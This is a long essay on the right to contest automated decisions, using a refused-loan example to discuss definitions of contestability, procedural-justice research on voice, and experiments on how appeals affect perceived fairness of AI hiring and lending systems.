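# The right to challenge automated decisions as a source of agency and legitimacy

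## What it means to contest an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. Banks use software to grant or refuse loans, employers to screen applicants, public agencies to set benefits, and online platforms to remove posts. Contestability is the ability of the person concerned, called the decision subject, to demand, on stated grounds, that the decision-maker review and change a decision it has made. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a right of this kind for some fully automated decisions. Many lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists defend contestability more generally, arguing that it gives people back some agency and makes the systems that decide about them more legitimate.

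Refused credit is the standard example in this literature. Suppose that Ruth, a self-employed electrician, asks her bank for $15,000 to replace her van. The bank's software uses her application and credit file to estimate the probability that she will repay, and approves applicants whose estimate is above 90%. Ruth's estimate is 86%, so the bank refuses. Her credit file lists a $2,000 debt as unpaid, although she paid it off in the spring. With a correct file, her estimate would have been 93%.

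Ruth can get the refusal changed only if several things happen in order. The bank has to tell her that it has refused and that she may challenge the refusal. It has to give her its reasons, in particular the supposedly unpaid debt, so that she can see whether she has anything to object to. She then needs somewhere to file her objection, and someone has to review it, first inside the bank and perhaps later at an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. If she is right, there has to be a remedy, such as a fresh decision on the corrected file or compensation for the jobs she lost without a van. An appeal is the formal procedure that carries an objection from filing to remedy. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, pieced together much the same sequence from submissions to an Australian government consultation. None of the submissions described how someone would file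 for a review, beyond stating that the route should be clear.

A failure early in the sequence makes the later steps worthless. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on American states that used software to make decisions and then failed to notify people, explained the decisions badly, or gave too little information about how to appeal. They also cite researcher Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. Of these, 230 had appealed against a platform's moderation, and many of them found no instructions for appealing or never received an answer.

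### What makes a refusal wrong

Ruth complains that the bank got its decision wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two senses in which a decision can be correct. It is normatively correct if it matches the fact that the decision-maker cares about, in this case whether Ruth would repay. It is epistemically correct if it matches what her true circumstances warrant, given the risk the bank has chosen to accept.

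We can state the second notion formally. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with features x repays, and let τ be the bank's threshold, here 0.9. The epistemically correct decision is to approve when p(x) > τ. The bank never sees p and may not have the right x, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂, and the features in its records, x̃, and approves when p̂(x̃) > τ. Freiesleben and colleagues call a refusal epistemically contestable when these two rules lead to different decisions. In Ruth's case they do, because x̃ contains a debt that is not in x.

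They list three kinds of evidence that should move a decision-maker who takes its own principles seriously. The first is incorrect data, the kind of evidence Ruth has. The second is what they call predictive multiplicity, meaning that the bank could have trained an equally accurate and well-founded model that would have approved her. The third is overruling evidence, which the model had no way to take into account, such as a signed two-year contract that guarantees her income. Predictive multiplicity seems the weakest reason to reverse the refusal outright. If two equally good models disagree about Ruth, her estimate is unreliable, but that alone doesn't show which model is right.

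The difference between epistemic and normative correctness matters in lending. Suppose the file had been accurate and the 86% repayment estimate sound. About 86 in every 100 such applicants would repay, but the bank would knowingly refuse them all because it wants better odds. Most of these refusals would be epistemically correct but normatively wrong. An applicant would also struggle to prove a normative error, since nobody can observe whether a refused borrower would have repaid. A student whom software flags for cheating is better placed, because whether the student cheated is already a fact.

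Freiesleben and colleagues hold the bank to its own standards. They reason that most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and that a bank will find arguments based on its own commitments hardest to resist. This approach gives no argument to an applicant who thinks a 90% threshold is itself unfair.

### Neighbouring ideas

Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision next time. The bank might tell Ruth that it would have approved her if her income were $5,000 higher. A statement of this form is a counterfactual explanation, the usual way of giving such advice. Contestability concerns the refusal she already has. An applicant who follows the advice accepts the refusal as correct, while one who contests it thinks it may be mistaken. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse assumes a cooperative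 relationship. A challenge is adversarial, and the bank may have an interest in hiding its errors.

Huang and Grote also observe that the facts useful for recourse and for a challenge tend not to overlap. Ruth can try to raise her income but cannot change her race or age, and a refusal based on her race would give her a strong ground for complaint. When the data are wrong, though, the same fact can matter for both. If the bank tells Ruth that the unpaid debt made the difference, she has recourse if she still owes the money and a ground for challenge if she has paid. In the second case, a bank that offered only recourse would be advising her to pay a debt she no longer owes.

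An explanation of the refusal helps Ruth, but she can have a very good one and still be unable to contest the decision. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui (2025), in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, point out that contestability also requires channels through which people can intervene and ask for a correction. Some information helps a challenger without being an explanation. If the bank disclosed that its model's prediction about her was very uncertain, this would strengthen her case without explaining the refusal, which is why Huang and Grote prefer the wider word "information". Lyons and colleagues also note that a decision-maker can in theory shape an explanation to make the reader less likely to object.

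Human oversight means that someone at the bank watches what the software does and can override it. This can happen without Ruth's knowledge, and even when she asks for it, it may not achieve much. The GDPR lists a right to human intervention, a right to express one's point of view and a right to contest side by side. In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, the Italian legal scholar Claudio Sarra (2020) argues that the right to contest must therefore go beyond the other two. An employee could rerun the software, see that it worked as designed, and confirm the 86%. Ruth would have had her human intervention, but nobody would have considered her evidence about the debt. If she wrote to say that the refusal was unfair, and the bank thanked her and closed the matter, she would have had voice, the chance to state her case to the decision-maker, whether or not it alters the outcome. For Sarra, contesting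 is "an articulate act of defense" in which Ruth brings arguments and evidence, and someone has to answer them and reach a judgment.

Sarra is also doubtful about the human reviewer because employees may simply confirm the system's results. An employee who overrules a system with a good record has to justify the decision to the organisation, while one who confirms the result does not. Sarra gives no data for this prediction, but the incentive is easy to recognise.

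Opting out comes at the start of the process, when Ruth might ask the bank not to score her by software. The closest right Sarra discusses is the GDPR's right to object, which lets people oppose the processing of their data itself. If the processing is for direct marketing, they need not give a reason, and it must stop. The right to contest applies only where the law already permits a fully automated decision, so it cannot be a complaint about automation itself. Ruth may have been content for software to score her. Her complaint is that the score rests on a debt she does not owe.

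The bank might answer Ruth that its software predicts repayment correctly for, say, nineteen customers in twenty. That is a reason to use the software, but it doesn't show that the decision about Ruth was correct, since she may be the twentieth. Huang and Grote use "justification" to mean the defence of a system across everyone it affects. Experts do this, and the burden of proof lies with the developers and the institutions that use the system. In a challenge, the person the decision is about, usually a layperson, has to find the error herself.

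On this view, audits, in which specialists test a system over many cases, belong with justification. They can reveal patterns Ruth cannot see, for instance that applicants from her neighbourhood score four points lower than others with the same finances. An auditor can also finish without anyone reopening her file. Several of the Australian submissions recommended audits and independent oversight alongside individual challenges, partly because bias is hard to detect from one case. KPMG's Future AI Forum objected to leaving victims with the whole burden of challenge.

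### A narrow and a broad definition

Some writers use the term "contest" much more loosely. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on the regulation of public-sector AI, counts control over input data, requests for revision and audits as ways of contesting, and includes system operators and third parties among the challengers. Hirsbrunner and colleagues sort the literature by timing. Some writers place contestability after a decision, some add opportunities before it, and others want it throughout the life of a system.

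Huang and Grote place contestation after the decision. For them, a decision is contestable if its subject receives information she can use to demand that the decision-maker revoke it, where "revoke" covers remedies including review, correction and a rerun. The information must show a serious possibility of error, which they treat as enough to trigger a review but not to overturn the decision.

Ruth's receipt for the $2,000 meets the standard for a review. Whether it also overturns the refusal depends on how the software assesses the corrected file. Another applicant with the same receipt, whose estimate rose only from 70% to 77%, would be entitled to a review but would still be refused. The advantage of the lower standard for a review is that Ruth does not have to prove her case with figures that only the bank holds.

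This account leaves out two things. Huang and Grote assume that the decision is fully automated, which excludes cases where a loan officer decides with the software's estimate on the screen, and they concede that this assumption is often unrealistic. More awkwardly, they define contestability by the information the bank provides, and treat the duty to receive an objection and act on it as a background condition. They acknowledge that information is only "a basis" for a demand that also needs legal support. But a bank could still satisfy their definition by sending Ruth every figure it held, even if it never opened her letters.

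The broad definition comes from design research. Alfrink (2024), in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, defines contestability as "openness and responsivity to dispute" and treats it as a quality of the whole system, including the people who build and run it. The dissertation includes a framework of five features of contestable systems and six development practices. Alfrink and three co-authors derived it from a systematic literature review, in which they screened 2,707 records and kept 19.

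The features are built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. The practices include safeguards before launch, development methods that bring affected people into arguments about the design, quality checks before and after launch, and third-party oversight. In the loan example, disputes can begin long before Ruth applies. Borrowers could argue with the bank about whether a person's neighbourhood should count at all. A second system, outside the bank's control, could check the bank's decisions and flag disagreements for a human to review.

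Amsterdam's parking enforcement illustrates why the wider view appeals to designers. Camera cars photograph number plates, and software checks whether the driver has paid. Alfrink reports that it became clear only after the launch that some cars deserved an exemption, such as those stopping at the kerb to unload. The city then added human review as a last step before a fine, along with a web page where drivers can see the photographs and object. The web page helps a driver contest a wrong fine, while the review step protects drivers who would never have objected. Under the narrow definition, adding the review step would count as justification, even though it changes the system.

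The broad definition sets no threshold for the evidence that would entitle Ruth to a reversal, and a bank could do well on most of the eleven elements while rejecting every individual objection. Alfrink presents the framework as a starting point for testing, so it may be unfair to expect more precision from it. Huang and Grote give a practical reason for separating the broad and narrow senses, which seems right to me: the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may be quite different from the information one applicant needs. Claims about how people feel and behave after an adverse decision need the narrow sense, plus a working channel for objections. The broad sense is more useful for faults that affect thousands of decisions and that no single applicant could spot.

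### An end or a means

People outside academia also disagree about what contestability is for. In April and May 2019 the Australian government consulted on voluntary ethical principles for AI, one of which was contestability. It received more than 130 written submissions from companies, universities, public bodies, community organisations and individuals, and published 116 of them. Lyons and colleagues read all 116, found 65 that used terms such as "contest", "appeal" or "redress", and sorted the relevant passages into themes.

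The submissions did not agree on whether contestability is an end in itself or a means to something else. Many accepted it as a principle in its own right, most without giving a reason. One called it fundamental to democracy that power over other people's lives should be open to challenge. Another, from a group at Monash University, warned that without contestability, failing systems could go undetected for long periods, which is an argument from usefulness. The case for contestability as an end was therefore weaker than the number of its supporters might suggest. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University argued instead that contestability matters exactly to the extent that it contributes to accountability. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, described it as an opportunity for people to exercise their autonomy, and pointed out that people differ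 in the knowledge, money and time they have to use it.

The submissions agreed more on how a challenge should work. Most described it as an appeal after the decision, modelled on existing procedures for human decisions. National Australia Bank wanted the same accountability for human and automated decisions, and warned that a human who remakes a contested decision may introduce bias and produce results that can't be reproduced. Lyons and colleagues caution that the findings may have limited reach, because most submissions came from academics and the private sector, and the people worst affected by automated decisions were largely absent.

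Lyons and colleagues explain why the dispute matters in practice. A decision-maker cannot easily drop contestability if it is a principle of its own, but might replace it with another tool if it merely serves some other principle. A bank that had sent Ruth a clear explanation, for example, could then claim to have met its duty of transparency without offering her an appeal. Those who defend contestability as a means also need to provide some evidence that it works.

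Much of the case for a right to challenge automated decisions rests on two claims. One is that people who can challenge these decisions feel more agency and accept the system as legitimate. The other is that clear procedures and clear substantive reasons serve the rule of law by exposing arbitrary decisions, meaning those made without reasons or rules that anyone can hold the decision-maker to. Legitimacy can be perceived or normative. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that they should obey it. Normative legitimacy is the decision-maker's actual entitlement to decide, whatever people believe. A customer could therefore accept a decision that a bank had no right to make, or reject one that it had every right to make.

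## Why being heard can make people accept a decision against them

Many appeals fail. Suppose Daniel has a receipt like Ruth's, but the bank corrects his file and still refuses him. If a right to challenge makes people accept the systems that decide about them, Daniel should think better of the bank than if it had never heard him. Psychologists have studied this kind of reaction since the 1970s under the name procedural justice, mostly in courts, police work and employment. They measure how fair people judge a process to be, as distinct from its outcome, and call this procedural fairness.

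Earlier theory gave little reason to expect such a reaction. According to equity theory, which dates from the 1960s, people judge fairness by comparing what they receive with what they put in. *Voice Content*, a master's thesis by Menke (1990), reviews the experiments that contradicted this view. People who went through a procedure they considered fair were more satisfied than others who had put in and received the same amount, even when the outcome was bad. Procedure seems to affect people's view of the authority more than their view of the result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, two psychologists who reviewed the field in 1988, concluded that procedure has especially strong effects on attitudes to institutions. Daniel might therefore come to respect the bank but remain just as unhappy about the loan.

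### A better outcome or a better standing

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research by studying legal disputes. In their 1975 book, they distinguished between a disputant's decision control, which is power over the verdict, and process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments used to reach it. A loan applicant has no decision control, since the bank decides, but gains some process control if the bank must look at the documents the applicant sends.

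Thibaut, Walker and their co-workers compared five ways of settling a dispute, ranging from bargaining, in which the parties keep all control over the decision, to a procedure in which a judge both investigates the case and rules on it. People liked bargaining least and the adversary procedure most. In the adversary procedure, a third party makes a binding decision, but each side chooses a representative to collect and present its evidence. So people were willing to give up control over the decision as long as they kept control over their own case. Thibaut and Walker argued that the reason was practical, because a dispute needs settling and someone who cannot dictate the result can still improve it by making sure the judge hears the right facts.

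This is the root of the error-correction account, the view that people value an appeal because it can reverse mistakes. In its simplest form, the value of an appeal is

V = e × r × g

where e is the chance that the decision was wrong, r is the chance that a review would put it right, and g is what the person would gain from the correction. If a review can never change anything, r is zero and so is V. If wrong decisions become three times as common and nothing else changes, the appeal becomes three times as valuable.

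Lind and Tyler proposed a different explanation in 1988, the group-value model, which they developed in 1992 into a relational model of authority. They observed that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to. When an authority listens to people and takes what they say into account, it shows them that they are respected members of the group. On the standing account, an appeal that cannot change the result should still make people feel more fairly treated, provided that someone gives it real consideration. Its value also shouldn't depend much on how often the decision-maker errs, because a person deserves a hearing even from an authority that is usually right.

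The two accounts are compatible. Lind and Tyler accepted that people want good outcomes, and argued only that other things matter too. But the standing account also predicts something the other account gives no reason to expect: voice should matter more to people who feel they belong. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2004) tested this in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Group belongingness and procedural justice*. People reacted more strongly to whether they had voice when their peers had included them in a group than when their peers had shut them out. This supports the standing account, but it also raises a doubt about how widely the account applies. A citizen before a court belongs to the community that the court represents, whereas a customer refused credit by a bank's software, or a stranger applying for a job, may not feel that they share any group with the organisation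 that turned them down.

### Voice that cannot change the result

*Young children are more willing to accept group decisions* (Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello, 2018) describes a classic 1977 experiment by Robert Folger. Ten-year-old boys worked for a reward, which a "manager" of their own age then divided. Some of the boys could tell the manager how they wanted it divided, while others could not. When the manager kept the larger share, the boys who had spoken were more satisfied with what they got than those who had not. They also rated the procedure as fairer, whether or not the shares were equal.

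Folger's result shows that voice can make a bad outcome easier to accept, but it doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. The boys spoke before the manager divided the reward, so a boy with a small share could suppose that he would have received even less if he had kept quiet.

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley addressed this problem in 1990 by varying when people could speak. They set students a goal for how much work to complete on a task. One group could give its views before the experimenter fixed the goal, another only afterwards, when they could no longer change it, and a third had no chance to comment. The students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards judged it less fair, but still fairer than the students who never spoke.

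Students who spoke after the goal was set could not win an easier one, so error correction does not easily explain why speaking helped them at all. Speaking before the goal was set helped more, as one would expect if people also want influence. An ordinary appeal follows a decision, but it resembles speaking early because the reviewer has yet to decide. An appeal to an employee who cannot change the software's result is much closer to speaking late.

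Other studies from the 1980s had similar results. Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick found in 1985 that people with more process control gave higher fairness ratings, and that the increase was as large among people with little decision control as among people with a lot. Musante, Gilbert and Thibaut had reported in 1983 that a chance to express a view made both the procedure and the decision seem fairer, whether or not the view could affect the decision. That finding goes against the explanation Thibaut had given earlier with Walker.

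Much of this evidence comes from questionnaire ratings, which tell us little about what people would do. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, by Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, reports an economic experiment that measured behaviour. Subordinates who could state an opinion before a decision treated the authority more kindly afterwards, whatever it had decided.

The other study, *More Money, More Problems?* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2017), took place at an Indian clothing manufacturer where more workers quit after a scheduled pay rise, especially those whose expectations had been furthest from the rise they got. Just after the rise, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group of workers a survey about job conditions, their supervisors and their satisfaction at work. The survey removed almost all of the extra quitting. It came too late to change the pay rise,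 so it was a real-world case similar to late voice. But the workers may have hoped that the firm would act on their answers in future, so the hope of influence could still explain some of the effect.

People may not need to use the opportunity to be heard. *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, found that having the chance to speak predicted how fair they judged the procedure, while speaking did not. If that holds for appeals, a bank that offers one may seem fairer even to customers who never appeal. Both accounts can explain this, because an unused right to appeal may still protect customers against mistakes or show that the bank would take them seriously.

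Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, combined 45 independent samples and found that procedural fairness affects people's reactions more when the outcome is poor. Ruth would probably pay little attention to the bank's appeals page if the software had approved her loan. People whom a system has refused should therefore benefit most from a fair hearing, and they also have the most reason to look for mistakes.

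### When people are asked and then ignored

Being heard can also backfire. Some people who had the chance to speak but could see that it gave them no influence rated the procedure as less fair. Menke reports that researchers call this the frustration effect and traces it to Folger's 1977 work and a 1979 paper by Folger, Rosenfield, Grove and Corkran. Menke attributes the effect to people coming to see the invitation to speak as a "sham".

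Grocke and colleagues found something similar in much younger subjects. They had 160 children, aged three and five, play a game with two puppets, a pig and a cow. The group had to open one side of a box of stickers. One side gave every player two stickers, and the other gave three to one puppet, two to the other and one to the child. The puppets always chose the unequal side, but how they treated the child varied:

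- they ignored the child;
- they asked for the child's opinion and then overruled it;
- they asked, overruled the child and gave a reason, such as that it was the pig's birthday;
- they did all of this and also asked the child to agree.

Children of both ages protested less when the puppets asked for their agreement. When the puppets ignored them, the three-year-olds protested less than the five-year-olds, but they protested more when the puppets asked for their opinion. The researchers suggest that the younger children may not have expected a say until they were offered one, and then minded that it made no difference. The calming effect of asking for agreement should be interpreted with some caution, because a child who has just said yes has less reason to protest, and the researchers left out three children who kept refusing.

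The frustration effect does not obviously favour either account. On the error-correction account, an empty invitation to speak is useless, and the person has wasted some effort and lost some hope. On the standing account, it is an insult, because someone asked for the person's view and then showed that it didn't count. The late speakers in the 1990 goal-setting experiment may have escaped this reaction because the goal was already fixed when they spoke, so they had less reason to feel misled. This is only a guess, but if it is right, telling people honestly what an appeal can change matters as much as inviting them to appeal.

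Folger et al. (1996), in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, argued that several negative findings on voice in disputes were weak evidence because the experiments had changed other things at the same time. In three new studies without this fault, people preferred the procedures that gave them the most voice. Folger et al. added that other factors, including the role of the decision-maker, also affect fairness.

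In Menke's own experiment, 104 undergraduates were asked to imagine that they sorted packages for a delivery company and to watch a video of a performance appraisal. Menke varied how effective the students thought their comments would be and how well the appraiser treated the employee. Better treatment and greater expected influence each raised the students' ratings of procedural fairness. The evidence is modest, since each group had 26 students and all were playing a role, but it fits the 1990 result, in which the chance of influence added to the benefit of speaking.

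### Varying how often the software is wrong

These experiments varied what people could say and whether it could affect the decision, but not how often the decision-maker was wrong, which is where the two accounts' predictions differ most clearly. Experiments on appeals against automated loan decisions have the same limitation. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) filled this gap in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, a study of software that screens job applications.

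Wang and colleagues used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Because the researchers set each feature at random, the other features average out over thousands of choices. Comparing how often people choose options with and without a feature therefore shows how much it adds to an option's chance of being chosen. The researchers recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Three-quarters of them said that AI had evaluated them before. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems, for a total of 30,704 system descriptions.

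Each description showed the job seekers whether the AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. It also gave the share of qualified applicants that the system wrongly rejected, which was 10%, 20% or 30%. Four other features were either present or absent: a meaningful explanation, an opt-out that let applicants ask for a human evaluation from the start, an independent audit for bias, and an appeal, which the researchers described as human re-review after a rejection. One pair offered a choice between an AI that decided alone, gave no explanation and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, and a human who decided on the AI's suggestions, with an explanation but a wrongful rejection rate of 30%.

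The job seekers chose a system with an appeal 57.9% of the time and a system without one 42.3% of the time, so the appeal raised the probability of choice by 15.6 percentage points. The table shows the effect of each feature and how that effect changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%.

| Feature | Increase in probability of choice | Change in that increase as errors rise from 10% to 30% (90% confidence interval) |
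|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | 0.272 | −0.046 (−0.067 to −0.025) |
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 (−0.020 to 0.022) |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 (−0.016 to 0.026) |
| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 (−0.011 to 0.030) |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 (−0.009 to 0.032) |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the probability that job seekers chose an option by 0.285. Involving a human in the decision raised it by about the same amount, and offering an appeal raised it by a little over half as much. Job seekers valued the audit least, although it is the only one of these features designed to detect a pattern of errors across many applicants.

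Applicants also valued the appeal as more than a way of reaching a human being. They valued it slightly more, by 0.025, when a human had already made the decision, although this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed the choices with a different model. If reaching a human were the appeal's only purpose, applicants would have valued it less in those cases.

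### The value of an appeal stays flat

The change in the value of the appeal, 0.001, is close to zero. A small and statistically insignificant change doesn't usually show that there is no effect, since the study may have been too small to detect one. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any change large enough to matter. They set that limit at 0.05 in either direction and published their plan before they examined the data. The appeal passed at 0.05 and at a stricter limit of 0.03, and the audit, the opt-out and the explanation passed at 0.05.

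A limit of 0.05 is about a third of the whole effect of the appeal, but it is still far below what a simple error-correction account predicts. In the published figures, a cut of 20 percentage points in wrongful rejections was worth 0.285, or roughly 0.014 per point. Suppose that applicants expected an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. The appeal would then reduce the wrongful rejection rate for qualified applicants by 5 points when the software wrongly rejects 10% of them, and by 15 points when it wrongly rejects 30%. Its value should therefore rise from about 0.07 to about 0.21, an increase of about 0.14.

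In the experiment, the appeal was already worth 0.150 at an error rate of 10%, and its value hardly changed at higher error rates. If applicants valued the appeal only for reversing errors, even the upper end of the confidence interval, a rise of 0.022, would mean they expected it to reverse only about 8% of wrongful rejections. An appeal that weak should have been worth about 0.01 at the lowest error rate, not 0.150. This calculation assumes that people value an error reversed as much as an error avoided. Few job seekers would do this calculation, but the gap is large enough that a rough sense of the same trade-off should have shown up in their choices.

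The results for human involvement were less clear. Its advantage was 0.285 when the software wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The error-correction account predicts that the advantage will rise with the error rate. The drop at 30% contradicts this, but it also disappeared under the alternative model. A more informative comparison is between AI that only makes suggestions, where a human can see the applications it would reject, and AI that screens first, where nobody looks at them. Applicants who wanted a human to catch mistakes should have preferred the first arrangement more strongly as mistakes became more common. They did prefer it, by 0.030, but the preference was the same at every error rate. Wang and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it carries less weight than the main test.

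### Other ways to explain the flat line

Wang and colleagues conclude that their results count against a simple error-correction account and are consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. They don't claim to have proved the standing account, and they have good reason to be cautious.

Applicants were not told how well the appeal worked. They may have reasoned that a company whose software makes many mistakes would also run a poor review. Then r would fall as e rose, and the value of the appeal could stay level even if people cared only about correcting errors. They may also have assumed that a company willing to review its rejections probably makes fewer mistakes than the stated rate. Either way, the flat line would come from what people inferred about the company rather than from respect.

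Applicants may also have wanted the job more than a correct decision. An appeal gives every rejected applicant a second chance, including those the software was right to reject. The error rate in the experiment concerned only qualified applicants, so a job seeker who doubted her own qualifications could learn little from it about her chances. She would value a second chance at any error rate. This possibility weakens the case against Thibaut and Walker, whose disputants wanted a better outcome for themselves. It matters less for the narrower claim that people want appeals in order to correct mistakes.

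The format of the experiment could also produce a flat line across error rates. Someone comparing eight pairs of systems, each with six features, may prefer the one with more good features without considering how they work together. The audit results fit this explanation, since audits also kept their value at every error rate. Audits give no applicant a hearing, so the standing account offers no particular reason to value them. The researchers found that excluding responses that showed signs of carelessness hardly changed the results, but people can answer carefully and still add up features one by one.

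The choices were hypothetical, and appealing took no real effort. A real applicant who appeals has to spend time on it, wait for an answer and perhaps lose again. That would make people think harder about whether an appeal is likely to succeed, so the error rate might matter more in real life than it did in the study. The researchers also never tested a system that makes no errors. The error-correction account implies that an appeal against such a system is worthless. If people had still valued one, that would have been stronger evidence against the account than a value that stayed flat between error rates of 10% and 30%.

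Even if all these objections were set aside, error correction would be only one of several possible explanations for the experiment's results. Wang and colleagues observe that standing, dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same pattern. A wish for control might too. They cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment is too small to improve the forecasts much. To separate these motives, researchers would have to ask applicants whether an appeal made them feel respected, in control or protected, and then see which feelings explained their choices.

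### Choosing a system and thinking it legitimate

The effect of 0.156 measures which of two systems people preferred, not whether an appeal made anyone think the employer was entitled to decide by software. Wang and colleagues measured perceived legitimacy separately, with one question about whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide in this way. The average answer was 2.85 on a five-point scale, just below the midpoint. The average for intention to apply to such employers was 3.24.

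The two answers were closely related, with a correlation of 0.65, so people who doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring were generally less keen to apply. But 7.8% of the sample, about 150 people, rated its legitimacy below the midpoint and their intention to apply above it. This group is easier to interpret than the gap between the two averages, which may mean little because each average comes from a single question about a different thing. Someone who needs work may apply wherever there is a vacancy, so an employer can't take a large number of applications as proof that applicants accept how it chooses. Even if they did accept it, that wouldn't settle whether the employer is entitled to choose that way.

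## What people report when an automated decision can be appealed

Wang and colleagues asked job seekers to choose between hiring systems, but did not reject anyone. Other researchers present a decision against someone, vary whether that person can appeal, and ask participants how fair the process seems. In some experiments participants imagine that the decision is about them, and in others they read about a stranger. Someone who reads about Ruth's refusal hasn't lost a van as she did, so they may be more likely than she is to call the bank's procedure fair.

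People's reports also depend on the question they are asked. Researchers can ask whether the process was fair, whether the applicant had a say, whether the applicant could influence the result, or whether the organisation is entitled to decide. Only the last measures perceived legitimacy. An appeal might improve some answers without changing the others.

### Kim's loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, analysed answers from 267 people recruited online. The participants read about Kim, a fictional customer who applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank asks for ten pieces of information, including income, credit score, employment status and number of dependants. A few hours later, the bank emails Kim to refuse the loan.

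Every participant read this much. The researchers then varied four features of the story at random:

- **Explanation.** Some participants saw only the list of information the bank had asked for. Others also learned how much weight each item had carried and what changes would have led the bank to approve the loan.
- **Human oversight.** Either the software decided alone, or a bank employee checked the cases in which the software's confidence was low.
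- **Contestability.** Some participants read that Kim could not contest the refusal, because of time constraints. Others read that Kim could object and send further information, which the same system would reassess. A third group read that Kim could ask a human who had played no part in the refusal to make a completely new decision, using the information Kim had already sent.
- **Stakes.** Kim wanted the money either for a house or for a holiday.

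Together these features make 24 versions of the story. Each participant read only one, so about 11 people read each version, but nearly 90 read about each of Kim's three positions on contesting the refusal.

Participants then rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The procedural fairness score averaged seven answers, on whether Kim had a say and could influence the result, and whether the process was consistent, unbiased, based on accurate factors, open to correction and ethical. The informational fairness score averaged four answers about how well the bank had explained itself. One more question measured overall fairness.

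Contestability raised procedural fairness. Yurrita and colleagues report the size of the effect as partial eta squared, which is

η² = A / (A + R)

where A is the variation in ratings that goes with the contestability condition and R is the variation that the four features and their combinations leave unexplained. The value was 0.14, or about a seventh. That is a large effect for a sentence or two in a short story about a bank. The two kinds of appeal did about equally well, and each scored clearly higher than no appeal.

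Human oversight made no difference to how fair participants found the procedure. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which is stronger evidence of no effect than a nonsignificant result alone. The stakes made no difference either, although participants regarded the house as the more serious purchase.

Explanations strongly raised ratings of informational fairness (partial eta squared of 0.22), but they did not make an appeal seem more valuable. The data were about 13 times as likely if explanations and appeals did not reinforce each other as if they did. This is strange because an applicant who gets no reasons from the bank has little to put in an appeal. Yet people who read about Kim, the applicant, gave the bank as much credit for offering an appeal whether or not it had explained its decision. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence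 of whether an appeal would work.

Procedural fairness mattered more than information to participants' overall judgment of fairness. Participants who rated the procedure one point higher tended to rate overall fairness 0.87 points higher, compared with 0.27 points higher for information. These are correlations, so some of the link may come from whether people liked or disliked the bank.

### Why the voice scores stay negative

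Yurrita and colleagues also examined the seven answers on procedure separately. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so its results are more tentative than the main finding. The answers on whether Kim had a say and whether Kim could influence the result relate most closely to theories of voice.

| What Kim could do after the refusal | Kim had a say (average, −3 to 3) | Kim could influence the result (average, −3 to 3) |
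|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and send information to the same system | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a new human for a fresh decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

All six averages are below zero. Participants clearly disagreed that Kim had a say when there was no appeal, and disagreed more mildly when there was one. The figures printed beside the two higher voice scores, 0.17 and 0.19, look like standard errors. If they are, both scores are reliably below zero.

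An appeal closed more than half of the gap between the voice score and neutral, but only about a quarter of the gap for influence. Participants seem to have thought that Kim would be able to speak but that it would probably not help much. On the error-correction account, which values an appeal for reversing mistakes, this should have made the appeal nearly worthless. The negative voice score is just as hard to reconcile with the standing account, which values an appeal as a sign of respect. Participants thought the process was fairer with an appeal, but they did not think the bank had heard Kim.

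Part of the explanation is that the procedural fairness score includes an item on whether the decision can be corrected. Contestability had a partial eta squared of 0.46 on this item, compared with 0.10 on having a say. Participants who had just read that Kim could appeal would naturally agree that the decision could be corrected, so some of the improvement in procedural fairness shows only that they had read the story. The smaller improvement in having a say is better evidence that the appeal changed how they saw the bank.

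Only one of the two appeals let Kim object and send evidence. In the other, a new human decided afresh and Kim could add nothing to the file, yet participants rated that appeal at least as highly for voice. They may have felt that a review by a human counts as being heard, or they may have rewarded the bank for offering any appeal at all. So people who say that an applicant had a say may not mean that the applicant could argue a case.

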